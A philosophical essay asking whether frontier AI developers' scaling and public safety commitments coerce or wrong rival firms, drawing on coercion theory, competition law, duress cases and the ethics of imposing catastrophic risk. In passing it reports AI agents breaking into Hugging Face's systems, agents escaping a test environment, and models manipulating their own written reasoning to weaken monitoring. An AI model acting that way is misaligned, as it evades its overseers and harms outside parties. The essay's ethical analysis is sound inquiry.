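This distinction helps with a harder version of the plain scaling case. Suppose A buys far more computing power than it needs and publicizes the purchase, hoping B will decide it cannot win and leave the market. Economists have long discussed firms that build oversized factories for the same reason. A intends the news to influence B's conduct, but it has bought the chips whatever B does, so the purchase is a commitment and not a threat. A also wants B to give up, so if B races instead, A's plan has failed, and B can hardly say that A was using the plan to make it race.

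In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished threats meant to deter from threats meant to compel. To deter someone, a person announces what will follow a certain act, then waits. Compelling someone to act usually requires setting a deadline, or starting to do harm and continuing until the other party complies. Scaling looks somewhat like compellence, since it is already under way and each release adds to the pressure on B. Schelling also pointed out that every coercive threat needs an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener believes that she won't be shot if she stands still. A race between developers lacks that assurance, because B cannot get A to ease off by training a larger model and may well make A go faster.

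B could still show that A had turned its scaling into a demand. The best evidence would be a message telling B what to do and what A would do in return. Without one, B could look at how A behaved:

- whether A held back a run that was ready to start while it negotiated with B
- whether A moved the starting date when B gave ground
- whether A had dropped similar plans after other competitors gave in
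- whether the run made little commercial sense except as leverage.

A public rule might be enough to make a proposal to a competitor. If a firm promised to answer any competitor's training run with one twice as large, it would make its conduct depend on theirs, presumably to influence them. Economists have similarly argued that a shop's promise to match any competitor's price can discourage competitors from cutting prices. The firm's promise would likewise be a threat against scaling, and a competitor that scaled anyway would be defying that threat.

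### What developers have said about their rivals

Leading developers have published statements that depend on what other developers do. We need to check whom each statement addresses and what, if anything, it demands of them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides what safeguards a dangerous model needs. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Under a "Marginal risk" clause added in April 2025, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in one of these areas if another developer builds or releases a system that crosses a danger threshold there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done so, and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay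 more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove it. The post that introduced the clause, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases such a system.

The clause is better understood as notice to the public of when OpenAI would consider itself free to relax a rule it had made for itself than as a threat to weaken its safeguards if competitors neglect theirs. OpenAI says only that it "could adjust" its requirements, which commits it to nothing, and its own conditions require that any change leave the world about as safe as before. Schelling's threatener also commits herself to something she would rather avoid, and lower safeguards would not obviously be a sacrifice for OpenAI. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring of its most capable training runs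 adds roughly 20% in computing overhead, and a firm that sheds part of such an overhead is not in the threatener's position. If the clause contains a demand, it is that competitors use better safeguards.

The clause may not last. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it announced a rewrite. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the existing framework to the new Astra model and linked to the April 2025 version. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework to codify newer practices, including structured safety arguments before training continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes pausing some training and holding back a model called GPT‑6.1 Astra when the company needs more time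 to meet its safety standards. Both decisions depend on OpenAI's own readiness, so a competitor could not bring the model's release forward or delay it by complying with anything.

Anthropic's conditions concern competitors more directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 24 February, replaced the company's old promise to pause with three commitments, each of which depends on what other developers do:

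1. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends once it no longer believes it has a "significant lead".
2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can.
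3. If a competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

The first commitment gives a competitor that wants Anthropic to keep waiting a reason to stay behind rather than race, because catching up may end Anthropic's delay. That is the only sense in which a competitor could take it as a threat. The second commitment comes closest to a proposal. Anthropic hopes that commitments like these will help avoid a "race to the bottom", so it has other developers' conduct in mind. But it addresses them only through a public document, and no single competitor can trigger the commitment, because the condition covers all of them. As far as the commitment is a proposal, Anthropic is offering to be careful if everyone else is, and a competitor that ignores the offer loses only Anthropic's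 promise of equal care.

Anthropic says it set these conditions because it does not want to bear the burden of restraint alone. Thomas Hobbes described the same difficulty in 1651 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). When nobody can enforce an agreement, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other party will follow. Hobbes wanted a sovereign to enforce agreements, and Anthropic suggests that outside bodies governing every relevant developer would probably be the best solution. Someone who refuses to go first in Hobbes's situation is protecting herself and need not be trying to make the other party do anything. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers went on, had "not yet arisen".

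People who followed the change disagree about how large it was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who had pushed for the change says that earlier versions of the policy already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replies that moving from an unconditional to a conditional policy is a massive change. Like the commenter, most readers seem to have taken Anthropic's earlier promise to be unconditional. The public loses the most from the change. A competitor that had counted on Anthropic to pause has also lost something it expected, but Anthropic has not asked it for anything in return.

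Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in place by 8 July, keeps the three commitments. In an April revision that it called mostly a clarification, Anthropic added that it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases to make its models safer. This makes the policy even less like a threat, because a competitor can no longer infer that Anthropic will carry on whenever none of the listed conditions holds.

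The third statement came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported that month that Altman had pledged OpenAI would match this. Anthropic had already acted, so Altman was responding to its commitment and had no need to ask for one. An earlier statement that OpenAI would admit evaluators if Anthropic did would have been an offer, because Anthropic could have refused and been no worse off than before.

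| Statement | Mainly addressed to | What it depends on | Demand on a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The public | A rival's dangerous system without comparable safeguards | None stated; at most, better safeguards |
| Anthropic, when in the lead | The public | No competitor close behind | None |
| Anthropic, when others are careful | The public, and competitors indirectly | Strong safety arguments from every relevant competitor | None; closest to an offer |
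| Anthropic, when a rival does better | The public | A better precaution at similar or lower cost | None |
| Altman, September 2026 | Anthropic and the public | A step Anthropic had already taken | None |

No developer presses a competitor to build a larger model in these statements. Any incentive the statements give competitors is mostly to be more careful, or in one case to stay behind. Developers could say different things to each other in private, but competition law gives them a reason not to, at least in the United States and the European Union, where rivals who agree to limit what they produce risk heavy penalties.

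### The conditional announcement case

The conditional announcement case passes all three tests. A wants B's dataset, tells B so, and makes its less guarded training run depend on B's answer. We also assume that B believes A and signs the licence to stop the run.

Even if A is lying about the condition and intends to start the run after B signs, it has still made a proposal, because what counts is what A told B. A might offer B a fee for the data. Philosophers call a proposal a "throffer" if it would leave the recipient better off than normal when she accepts and worse off than normal when she refuses. On the analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, throffers count as threats, because one compares the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline. If starting the run would put B below the baseline, the fee does not turn A's proposal into an offer.

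The predictive baseline depends on whether A had planned the run anyway. If A devised it only to pressure B, the run would not have happened without the proposal, so refusing leaves B worse off than if A had proposed nothing. A's internal budgets and planning documents would be the natural evidence of its plans, but they would not settle the moral baseline.

Even if A's proposal turns out to be coercive, it coerces B into licensing a dataset, not into racing. Suppose B refuses and starts a larger run of its own so as not to fall behind. B has then defied the threat, like a shopkeeper who hires a guard instead of paying protection money. The shopkeeper might fairly say that the racketeer forced her to hire the guard, and he may owe her the cost, but she did not do what he demanded. To support the claim that a rival coerced it into scaling, B would need a case in which A threatens B to make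 it train a larger model, which a competitor would be unlikely to want.

A has made a proposal, so the case meets the first requirement. It is harder to say whether the proposal is a wrongful threat, because A's training run is legal and the most obvious harm to B is losing customers to a stronger product.

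## Whether lawful competition can wrong a competitor

On the moral baseline, A's larger model makes B worse off only if it causes B to lose something B has a right to keep. B might lose customers, their revenue, and researchers who would rather work for whoever is ahead. B has rights over some of this. A customer who has signed a two-year contract owes B two years of payments, and a researcher who agreed to give three months' notice owes B those months. In *Lumley v Gye* (1853), a theatre manager had lured away a singer under contract to another manager, and English judges held that persuading someone to break such a contract can wrong the other party to it. But once their contracts run out, customers and researchers may go where they like, and B mostly fears losing business it expects to win later.

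### Mill and Ripstein on losing to a competitor

In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody has a right to business they lose to lawful competition. Earlier in the book he had held that society may interfere with a person only to prevent harm to others, so he had to explain why it should not protect traders from competitors who ruin them. He answered that harm to others is necessary to justify interference but not always sufficient. Anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment and wasted effort. Mill thought people in general do better if this does not deter anyone from competing, so society recognizes no right, "either legal or moral", of the losers to be spared. It intervenes only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force.

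This argument depends on competition serving the general interest. Mill defends free trade on the same ground, that goods are cheapest and best when sellers may produce as they please and buyers may go elsewhere. He keeps this defense separate from his principle of individual liberty, because anyone who sells to the public affects other people. He therefore sees no objection in principle to laws against adulterated goods, or to laws that make employers protect workers in dangerous jobs. Someone who thinks competition to build AI will end badly can accept what Mill says about examinations and still deny that it protects A. That would give the public a reason to restrain A, but it would not give B a right to its customers.

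Mill also says that many conflicts of interest come from bad social institutions and last as long as those institutions do. A developer that sees the AI race this way has a complaint about the lack of common rules. It has a complaint against A in particular only if A acted to prevent those rules, such as by lobbying against them.

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to the general interest. In *Force and Freedom* (2009), a study of Kant's political philosophy, he starts from each person's right to independence, which means that nobody else may decide what purposes her body and property serve. Someone violates this right by using what belongs to her without her permission or by damaging it, but not by changing the setting in which she acts, even if her property becomes much less useful to her.

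Suppose a ferryman loses his passengers to a new bridge. He still has his boat and may do what he likes with it. He has lost other people's willingness to pay him, which never belonged to him. If he had a right to keep his passengers, he could control how they spend their money and how the bridge's owner uses her land. They would be subject to his choices, which the right to independence rules out. Similarly, A's new model leaves B's computers, code and staff contracts as they were. B can still train and sell everything it could the day before, although fewer people may want it.

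Ripstein's argument protects A even if the race turns out to be bad for everyone, as long as A uses only what is its own and leaves other people's bodies and property alone. It also seems to protect a trader who competes out of hatred, since he too uses only his own money and premises. Mill's argument may not protect that trader, because Mill defends people who cause loss while "pursuing a legitimate object", and it is doubtful that ruining someone for its own sake is one.

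### Price wars and spite

Judges have had to decide how far a trader may go to drive out another. In the 1880s an association of shipowners tried to keep the Mogul Steamship Company out of the trade between China and London. The members cut their freight rates. According to Casebriefs, a website of summaries for law students, they also gave a 5 percent rebate to shippers and agents who dealt only with them, and anyone who used another line lost the rebate for the whole year. Mogul sued, but in *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co*, decided in December 1891 and reported in 1892, the House of Lords held that Mogul had no claim. On 26 December 1891 The Spectator described the case as being about shipowners' right to combine to secure a monopoly.

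The shipowners meant to damage Mogul's business, but only as far as was necessary to discourage it from sending ships, and they bore it no ill will. The Privy Council's *Attorney-General v. Adelaide Steamship* (1913) cites the Mogul decision for the view that someone who pursues his own trade in good faith can be justified in interfering with another's. Competition statutes would probably forbid the shipowners' arrangement in Britain today. But those statutes are mainly meant to protect buyers and the market, so it does not follow that Mogul had a right to its share of the cargo.

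Unlike Mogul, Edward Tuttle, a barber in Minnesota, won his case. He complained that Cassius Buck, a rich and influential banker, had set up a barber shop, hired a barber to run it and used his influence to draw away Tuttle's customers, all for no legitimate purpose of his own. In *Tuttle v. Buck* (1909), the state's supreme court upheld a verdict for Tuttle in an opinion by Elliott. Elliott knew that other judges had said a bad motive cannot make a lawful act wrong. He cited a case in which a landowner named Pickles started to drain water that would otherwise have reached the city of Bradford's supply, apparently to make the city buy him out. Lord Halsbury said in that case that "however ill the motive might be, he had a right to do it."

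Elliott replied that such statements are of little use until one knows which acts a person may do regardless of motive. Winning customers by charging less is normally fair. But a man commits a wrong if he opens a shop solely to drive out a competitor, without regard to his own losses, and means to close it once he has succeeded. Elliott wrote that "to call such conduct competition is a perversion of terms". But he thought Tuttle had not alleged enough, because Tuttle did not claim that Buck was running the shop at a loss or planned to close it afterwards. Without those facts, Buck might have been just a more energetic businessman with more capital. Most of the other judges disagreed with Elliott about whether Tuttle had alleged enough.

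The two decisions can be reconciled. In both, the defendants had deliberately harmed someone else's business and so needed a justification. The shipowners had one because they wanted the cargo for themselves, but Buck had none if Tuttle's allegations were true.

Elliott's two missing facts would be good evidence of spite in the AI industry, because an outsider can observe them more easily than a motive. Selling below cost would not be enough, since a developer may give a model away and still expect to profit from it later, or from the chips, advertising or cloud computing it helps to sell. Even a firm that cuts prices to bankrupt B and then raises them again is acting for profit rather than spite, though competition law restricts this practice, called predatory pricing. The head of one AI company may well dislike the head of another, but it would be surprising if anyone paid for a frontier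 training run out of dislike alone. Spite could make lawful scaling a wrong to B, but it probably explains very little of the scaling that developers complain about.

### Saving money at outsiders' expense

The philosopher Joseph Heath asks why we let firms treat each other in ways that would be objectionable elsewhere, such as trying to take away each other's livelihood. His answer, in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), is that competition over price and quality usually gets people what they want at low cost. It does so only when buyers know what they are buying, no firm can dictate prices, and whoever causes a cost has to bear it. When one of these conditions fails, economists speak of a market failure. Statutes correct many market failures, but legislators cannot foresee them all, and Heath holds that firms have a moral duty not to profit from the rest. On this *market-failures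 approach* to business ethics, a legal way of making money can be wrong.

A firm that gains an advantage by shifting its costs to outsiders breaks the rules that justify competition. For example, a factory that dumps waste in a river harms people who neither buy nor sell its goods. Because the price of its goods does not reflect this harm, the factory may go on producing even when the harm is greater than the benefit. B's lost sales are not a cost of this kind, although B is also outside the sales between A and its customers. When customers leave B for A's better model, B's loss is roughly matched by what A and the customers gain, and such losses are how competition moves money and staff to whoever uses them best.

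Whether A shifts costs by saving on safety depends on who bears any added risk. If A finds a cheaper way to run equally good tests, there is no added risk. If A sells a less reliable model at a lower price and tells its customers so, they bear the risk knowingly. If A hides the defect, it profits from their ignorance, which Heath also rules out. A firm shifts costs most clearly when it leaves out precautions that protect people who are neither its customers nor its investors. Hugging Face bore a cost of this kind when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, whether or not OpenAI had been trying to save money.

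A firm can gain a substantial advantage by skipping monitoring. Based on Constantin's figure for how much computing OpenAI's new monitoring uses, a firm with a fixed computing budget could put about a fifth more computing into training without it.

It is much harder to say how much precaution a firm owes. Every training run carries some risk, and A cannot owe it to outsiders to eliminate all of it. In principle, A should take the precautions it would take if it had to pay for all the harm it might cause, but nobody knows how to price a small chance of enormous harm. One could instead compare A with other developers who take better precautions at similar cost. This comparison works only while such developers exist, because A's duty would shrink whenever all developers cut back together.

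Even if A does shift risk onto outsiders, it does not obviously wrong B. Heath's theory explains why A's conduct is wrong, but A most obviously wrongs the outsiders, so B's complaint has to be about fairness. Imagine a marathon runner who takes a shortcut through a private garden. The gardener can complain about her flowers, and the runners he overtakes can complain too. None of them had a right to win, but they agreed to lose to faster runners on the understanding that everyone would run the whole course. Similarly, B has to accept losing customers to better or cheaper models, but it need not accept losing them because A saved money by skipping precautions and leaving other people to bear the risk. B can hardly make this complaint if it skips the same precautions.

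A could object that marathon runners sign up for a marked course, whereas A never agreed to B's idea of how to train a model safely. This objection is good when competent developers disagree about which precautions matter. It is weaker if A quietly falls short of a safety standard it has published, or skips a precaution its own engineers consider necessary.

B would also have to show that A won the customers because it saved on precautions. If a properly guarded model would have reached the market a month later and taken the same customers, A has cheated B of a month's sales. That might entitle B to compensation, and it is certainly a reason to want common rules. But it does not entitle B to cut its own precautions. The people at risk have done nothing to either firm, and they have not given B permission to endanger them just because A already has.

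### Threatening to do something lawful

In the conditional announcement case, A also makes a demand. Judges have long had to decide cases in which one business threatens another with something legal to get its way, which English lawyers call *lawful act duress*. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary (2021) of its main decision on the subject, someone who wants to escape a contract because of economic duress must prove that the threat or pressure was illegitimate, that it caused her to sign, and that she had no reasonable alternative. This test is close to Wertheimer's two prongs plus a causation requirement. In disputes between businesses, the claim usually fails because judges do not find the threat illegitimate.

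In *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher* (1994), Gallaher, the only English distributor of several popular cigarette brands, delivered CTN's order to the wrong warehouse, and thieves took it before Gallaher could move it. Gallaher wrongly but honestly believed that CTN had to bear the loss. It demanded the price, about £17,000, and threatened to stop giving CTN credit on future orders. CTN paid and later sued to get the money back. The Court of Appeal found no duress. Lord Justice Steyn reasoned that both were trading companies, that Gallaher was free to refuse credit for any reason or none, and that it believed in good faith that it was owed the money. He thought the control of monopolies was a matter for Parliament. He did not rule out duress by lawful threats between businesses, but expected it to be rare.

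The Supreme Court took up the question in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), with judgments by Lord Hodge and Lord Burrows. Times Travel was a Birmingham travel agent that sold almost nothing but the airline's tickets, and the airline was the only one flying directly between Britain and Pakistan. Several agents claimed that the airline owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline gave notice that it would end Times Travel's contract and cut its fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, both of which the contract allowed. It then offered a new contract under which Times Travel would give up any claim to past commission. It would not let one of Times Travel's directors take a draft away to get legal advice. Times Travel signed because it would otherwise have gone out of business. It later sued for the commission, which came to more than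 £1.2 million before interest.

The trial judge found that the airline had broken the old contract by not paying, and he set the new one aside. But he also found that the airline had genuinely believed it had a defence to the main claims. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and all five Supreme Court judges agreed that Times Travel was bound by the new contract.

Lord Hodge, writing for four of them, found only two situations in which English courts had released someone from a contract because of a lawful threat. In one, a person uses his knowledge of a crime to get something for himself, as when a bank's representatives hinted that they would prosecute a man for forgery unless his father took on his debts. In the other, someone who is open to a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the other party into giving it up. The owners of a ship called the *Cenk Kaptanoglu* did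 this after promising the ship to one customer and then hiring it out to another. They assured the first customer that they would find a substitute and pay full compensation. When it was too late to look elsewhere, they refused to provide the substitute unless the customer dropped its claims. Lord Hodge thought the airline had done nothing comparable. It had driven a hard bargain from a monopoly position, and English law has no general rule against that.

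Lord Burrows thought judges should ask whether the demand was justified. On his test, a demand that someone give up a claim is unjustified if the party making it has deliberately made that person more vulnerable and does not genuinely believe it has a defence to the claim. The airline had made Times Travel more vulnerable by cutting the agency's ticket allocation, so he would have found duress if the airline had known it owed the commission. Lord Hodge would have upheld the contract even if the airline had known. English law permits a party to demand a large sum as the price of doing business, and he saw no difference in principle between that and demanding that someone give up a valid claim.

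American law leaves more room for such claims. Under section 176 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a threat is improper if it breaches the duty of good faith under a contract with the recipient, or if what is threatened is a crime, a tort, a criminal prosecution or a bad-faith lawsuit. A second subsection, which Lord Hodge did not quote, applies only when the resulting exchange is unfair. A threat is then improper if carrying it out would harm the recipient without much benefit to the party making it, if that party's earlier unfair dealing made the threat much more effective, or if the threatened act is otherwise a use of power for illegitimate ends.

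### Whether A may demand the dataset

Both English judges would probably hold B to its licence. A does not claim that B already owes it the dataset, and it is not trying to escape a debt. Lord Burrows gives the example of a supplier that refuses to sell unless it is paid. The supplier need not believe it is already entitled to the money, since everyone who negotiates asks for things they do not yet have a right to. He also discusses *Dold v Murphy* (2020), in which a man who owned 6.2% of a New Zealand company refused to join a sale that his two partners badly wanted unless each paid him an extra 2 million Australian dollars. The court called him opportunistic but let him keep the money.

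B would have a stronger case if A had behaved like the owners of the *Cenk Kaptanoglu*. Suppose A had broken an agreement to share data with B, promised to make up for it, and waited until B had turned down other suppliers. A then announced the less guarded run and offered to call it off if B licensed the dataset and dropped its claim for the broken agreement. An English court might well set that licence aside.

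Under the Restatement, B's chances depend largely on the terms. If A pays a market price for the data, the exchange is probably fair, so the second subsection does not apply. If A pays nothing and has no use for the run except to frighten B, the threat looks improper. A's internal planning documents would matter in an American court too, because they could show whether A expected to gain anything from the run itself.

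A judgment upholding the licence would not show that A had treated B properly. Lord Hodge quotes with approval the legal scholar Jack Beatson, who admits that the traditional approach leaves "many forms of socially objectionable conduct unchecked". The English judges were worried that businesses could not rely on their contracts if courts set them aside too readily, but someone deciding whether to blame B for signing need not be so cautious.

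The legal cases are still useful for the moral question, because they show that a demand changes little when the threatened act is an ordinary commercial one. A may train a larger model and take B's customers with it, and it may offer not to in return for something it wants. A's omission of safeguards is harder to defend. The Australian textbook writers James Edelman and Elise Bant, whom Lord Hodge also quotes, think courts should hardly ever object to lawful commercial threats but could more readily object to non-commercial ones, such as a threat to foster rumours about a company. If A has dropped the safeguards only to alarm B, that part of its announcement is more like the threat to foster rumours than a threat to cut prices.

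If A has dropped safety precautions to save money, the link condition is easier to meet than it first appeared, even if B signs only because it fears losing customers. If A's new model would win those customers only because A had left other people to bear the model's risks, B fears losing them to something A has no right to do.

### Deception and broken promises

Mill's exceptions for fraud and treachery cover some conduct that no law forbids. B can't complain if A keeps its training plans secret, but it can if A lies about them. Suppose A privately and falsely tells B that it is about to release a far more capable model, and B rushes into a larger training run to keep up. Of the ways A might lawfully wrong B, this comes closest to making B scale. Even so, A has tricked B into scaling rather than coerced it, and B is partly to blame if it risked other people's safety because of a claim it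 could have checked. If A instead exaggerates its model's test results to win over B's customers, it wrongs the customers first, and B has the same sort of complaint as the runners who were overtaken.

A can also wrong B by breaking a promise it made to B. Suppose the two firms agree to finish the same safety tests before either releases its next model. B waits for its results while A releases early and takes the customers. A may have done nothing illegal, because courts do not enforce every agreement between competitors. Most of the judges in the Mogul case thought that the shipowners could not have enforced their agreement against each other, and Lord Watson held that any member could withdraw. Releasing in secret while B waits is the kind of treachery Mill had in mind, but A may wrong B much less if it withdraws openly and gives B time to change its plans.

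Most of what developers have promised does not fit this description. Anthropic's old promise to pause was to the public, so Anthropic owed competitors nothing under it. Altman's pledge about outside evaluators was closer to a promise to a competitor, but Anthropic was not relying on it.

A can therefore wrong B while scaling lawfully if it deceives B, breaks a promise to B, sets out only to ruin B, or wins B's customers by saving money at outsiders' expense. On Nozick's later view, such a wrong could make B's response involuntary even though A demanded nothing. But B would have to show that the wrong itself had narrowed its options. A competitor that honestly sells a better model with proper safeguards has not wronged B.

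## Whether imposing catastrophic risk makes lawful scaling a wrongful threat

If firm A loses control of its next model, or someone uses it to design a pandemic pathogen, firm B's managers and engineers could die along with the rest of the public, and none of them agreed to take that risk. This gives B a complaint unrelated to customers or revenue. The complaint may hold even if A is careful, because A can't properly safeguard its model if nobody yet knows how.

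The complaint succeeds only if A's run carries a real risk of catastrophe and if exposing people to such a risk without their consent can wrong them even when the catastrophe never comes.

### What developers and other experts say about the danger

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. OpenAI checks how its models behave in new situations mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before they act. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

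His warning is about continuing at full speed for much longer, so he does not concede that any run under way in September was irresponsible. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic, was blunter, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Axios reports. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction above 10%, agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger thinks Anthropic is trying its best, but says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one.

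Estimates from larger groups vary widely. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts anonymously in three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments did not change course. They could count any event that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so the figure is not comparable with Hubinger's. Saeri and colleagues also cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

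These numbers cover all developers over periods of five years or more, not a single training run. A's next run might account for a hundredth of the total, or much less, and B's complaint against A can only concern the part that A adds.

### When a risk wrongs someone

Everyone agrees that A may not kill B's engineers, but it is harder to say whether A may expose them to a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Sven Ove Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, takes the problem from Nozick, who asked in 1974 how small the chance of a harm must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. A cut-off such as one in a million looks arbitrary to someone who thinks that stealing even a pin violates a right. But without a cut-off, anyone who drives to the shops violates the rights of everyone in town by slightly raising each person's chance of dying.

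A right against all risk would forbid almost everything people do, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two responses. Defenders of the right can limit it to risks above a threshold, or they can say that rights can sometimes be overridden. If rights can be overridden, A's run infringes everyone's right to some small degree, and the dispute is over whether A has a good enough justification.

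*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) suggests considering what is normal, as well as what is probable, when assessing risk. Roughly, a harm is a serious risk in this second sense if it could happen without anything extraordinary occurring. This could count against a developer whose agents have already escaped from a test environment, since another escape would not be extraordinary, though an escape is still far less serious than a catastrophe.

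Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, appeals to autonomy to explain why imposing a risk can wrong someone even if the harm never happens. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, he holds that a person can direct her own life only if she has a variety of options. If someone lays traps in a field that a farmer often crosses, she has fewer safe routes than before, even if she never steps on a trap. Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk can harm someone in the same way, by leaving her with too few safe options. He concedes that not every risk does so, since a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from someone who never leaves the city. A risk of human extinction, by contrast, leaves a person with no safe option.

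The philosopher Thomas Rowe disagrees. Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence available to a reasonable person, and Rowe argues in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* that risks of this subjective kind do not themselves harm people. If the field never contained a trap, all the farmer's routes were safe, however alarming the evidence. This matters for Wertheimer's proposal prong, which tests whether A will leave B worse off than B ought to be. If Rowe is right, a run that was always going to end harmlessly left nobody worse off in that respect. A defender of the prong could answer that people are worse off than they ought to be whenever someone gambles with their lives, even if nobody is hurt.

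### Why driving does not settle it

A might compare its training run to driving, which we allow even though it kills people who never agreed to the risk. The comparison does show that a lack of consent is not enough to make a risk wrongful. If it were, any resident could forbid all driving in her town by withholding consent.

Hansson's explanation of why driving is acceptable doesn't help A much. He starts from a right not to be put at risk, which other considerations can override, and suggests that reciprocity is one of them. You may endanger me by driving because I may do the same to you. More generally, he thinks exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A nurse in Lagos cannot train a frontier model and so cannot expose A's shareholders to anything comparable. She may gain from A's model, but no arrangement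 ensures that she will. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted saw the same imbalance, judging AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governing bodies most responsible for dealing with them.

After a car crash, an insurer or a court can also make the driver pay. Endörfer thinks compensation probably plays a very large part in making useful but risky activities acceptable under theories that justify moral principles by what each person could accept. No developer could compensate the world for a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people, and an extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Madeleine Hayenhjelm proposes a related limit in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*. On one version, it is wrong to risk a harm too large for anyone realistically to repair.

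Neither a road death nor a permanent loss of control of AI can be repaired, so reparability can't be the whole difference between the two risks. But a town survives its road deaths, and its residents can learn from them and respond by lowering the speed limit or taking away a driver's licence. Nobody could learn in that way from losing control of AI for good.

### Small risks and large benefits

A could accept all this and still deny that it does anything wrong, because people may sometimes endanger others for a good enough reason. In *Moral Coercion*, Bazargan (2014) allows this when the act is likely enough to achieve something important and the chance of harm is low enough. Pachocki hopes that well-aligned AI will advance science, develop new therapies and bring material abundance. If A's run adds very little risk and makes such benefits much more likely, it may meet Bazargan's standard.

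Some people also think the danger is remote. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats it as grave but cites sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change the economy. If AI changes the world slowly, people will have more time to notice and correct mistakes.

A low probability does not make the risk small, though, when the possible harm is this large. Suppose A's run adds a one-in-ten-thousand chance that everyone dies. With about eight billion people alive, that comes to 800,000 expected deaths. A defender of the run can do similar arithmetic for the benefits, and if the model brings forward treatments that save several million lives, the run saves more lives than it is expected to take.

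Whether one should compare averages like this is disputed. Hansson points out that the method rules out preferring a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, because the second kills half as many people on average. Someone who particularly wants to avoid disasters might reasonably choose the first. Contract theorists, who ask what people would agree to if they did not know their place in society, also disagree. John Harsanyi thought people would compare averages, while John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible.

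The benefits also justify only as much risk as A has to take to get them. If A could produce the same medicines a year later with better monitoring, it has to justify the extra danger by what people gain from having them a year sooner. That gain could be large, since people the medicines would have saved will die during the delay. But A can't count everything AI might ever do as part of that gain.

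### Two reasons for B to race

Even if A's run imposes an unjustified risk on everyone, B still has to satisfy the link condition, which requires that the wrongful part of A's conduct be what moves B to act.

Many developers in B's position would race because they feared losing customers. Suppose A discovered how to make the same model perfectly safe. Customers would want it at least as much, so B would feel at least as much pressure to match it. B's managers may sincerely worry about the risk, but it is not why they trained a larger model. Heath's account of cost-shifting implies an exception when customers choose A's model only because A skimped on precautions.

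A different B might care little about customers. It believes A is about to build something dangerous, so it races to build a safer model first or to have defences ready. If A's model became perfectly safe, this B would have no reason to keep racing. The wrong A does is also what puts pressure on B, so B satisfies the link condition.

Actual developers are hard to sort into these two types. Pachocki writes that OpenAI sought much more computing power than it had planned because it saw this as the only way to be at the frontier of research and to influence the effects of artificial general intelligence. Wanting that influence may be a safety motive, but a firm at the frontier also gets the customers. If B has both motives and either would have been enough, asking what B would do without the risk gives a misleading result, because B would still race for the money even though the risk was one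 of its real reasons.

Situations in which the two motives conflict are more informative. If B's engineers find a serious flaw in A's safeguards, a B that races for safety will tell A about it, even if A would lose its customers if B kept quiet. If A is delayed, that B will also welcome the chance to slow down itself, while a B that races for customers will see a chance to win more of them.

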